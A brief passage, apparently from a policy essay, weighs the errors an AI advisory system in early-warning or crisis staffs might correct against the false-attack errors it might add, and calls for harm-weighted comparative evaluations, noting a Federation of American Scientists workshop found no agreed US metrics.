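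This is a strong argument against judging a safeguard only by how much influence it removes. It supports unrestricted advice less strongly, because some errors may do much more harm than others. If the 60 corrected errors were missed exercises and the 20 new ones were false attacks, the advice would do more harm than good if each false attack did over three times as much harm as a missed exercise. One model can also make the same mistake in every office that uses it, whereas human advisers may disagree, although a shared institutional memory can lead them all to the same mistake.

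Governments would need to compare staffs with and without the AI, count each group's errors, and weight each error by the harm it could cause. They would also need to compare the AI with simpler changes, such as a better display or a longer deadline. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for such comparisons.
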